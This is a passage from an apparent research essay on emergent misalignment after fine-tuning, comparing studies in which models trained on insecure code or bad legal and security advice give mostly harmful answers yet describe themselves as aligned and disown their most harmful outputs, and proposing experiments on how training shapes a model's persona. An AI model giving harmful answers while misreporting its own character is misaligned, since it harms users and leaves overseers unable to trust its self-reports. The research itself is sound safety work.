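Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call this an inverted persona. When they showed the insecure-code model its own answer beside an alternative, it recognised 97% of its least harmful answers as its own but only 14% of its most harmful ones. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its most harmful answers.

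The two studies conflict less than these percentages suggest. The inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on the graded questions about themselves, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. Vaugrante and colleagues found an average of 0.36 for models trained on insecure code. So training on insecure code seems to change a model's self-description moderately, but a forced choice between two extreme descriptions doesn't show the change.

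Defenders of the persona selection hypothesis could answer that a saboteur would naturally claim to be trustworthy, but it is less clear why training on bad legal advice would produce a saboteur while training on bad medical advice would produce an open villain. The difference may depend more on how researchers wrote the examples than on the field the examples cover. The three datasets that produced coherent personas all came from one earlier study, while the other three came from two other studies. Researchers could test this explanation by using one procedure to write both medical and legal examples.

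In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the activation directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, so a model could change along one without changing much along the other. This resembles the judgment–action gap, except that here the model is judging itself. If a model's self-description can diverge from its conduct this easily, its judgments of other people may be an even less reliable guide to the effects of its own training.

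### Tests that would decide

The simplest test is to measure the asymmetry in judgments of people and the asymmetry in fine-tuning across many models. If judgment explains learning, models with a larger asymmetry in their judgments should also show a larger one in fine-tuning.

If the true correlation were 0.5, the experimenter would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Models from one company share much of their training, so a sample that included several of them would need to be larger. A third factor, such as model size, could also produce a correlation without any causal link between the two measures.

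Comparing different acts within one model would avoid some of these problems. The experimenter would ask the model how likely a good and a bad assistant would be to perform each of, say, 30 acts, and then fine-tune a separate copy on each act. If training works like evidence about character, the acts that best distinguish the two assistants, by the model's estimates, should have the broadest effects. The analysis would need to control for the distance between the training and test prompts and for how surprising the answers were. If the estimates still helped to predict the results, prompt distance and surprise would not be enough to explain them.

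The list should include acts that reveal ability. When people judge ability, they give good performances more weight than bad ones. If models do the same, and if they learn from their own training in the same way, then training on brilliant answers should affect performance on other tasks more than training on foolish answers. If bad examples always had more influence, we would expect the reverse.

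A correlation would still not show the direction of influence. Vaugrante and colleagues found that training models on wrong trivia answers also changed their answers to a questionnaire about moral opinions, and that training on correct answers changed them back. This suggests that training on conduct can alter judgment, whereas the argument requires influence in the other direction.

To find out whether the asymmetry in judgment causes the asymmetry in learning, an experimenter would have to remove the first and see whether the second changes. The experimenter could train one copy of a model to give equally strong good and bad acts equal weight when judging strangers, and train a control copy on an unrelated rating task. Both copies would then train on the same good and bad examples. The experimenter would also need to check that the first copy's judgments had changed in formats it wasn't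 trained on, because the training might have altered only how it fills in a scale. Layer patching would be a poor substitute, because it can remove much more of the model's behaviour than the judgment in question.

A more precise test would vary what the same act reveals about character. Researchers could train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which conscientious teachers add unrequested security flaws to code to test their students, and another copy on documents in which saboteurs add the flaws. If training works like evidence about character, then training both copies on the same insecure code should make the first less misaligned than the second.

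None of the studies discussed here ran these tests. The experiment with Alice and Bob has the most similar design, since it changed what a model expected of a name, then measured how this affected later learning. A version about conduct would replace Spanish and capital letters with honest and dishonest acts.
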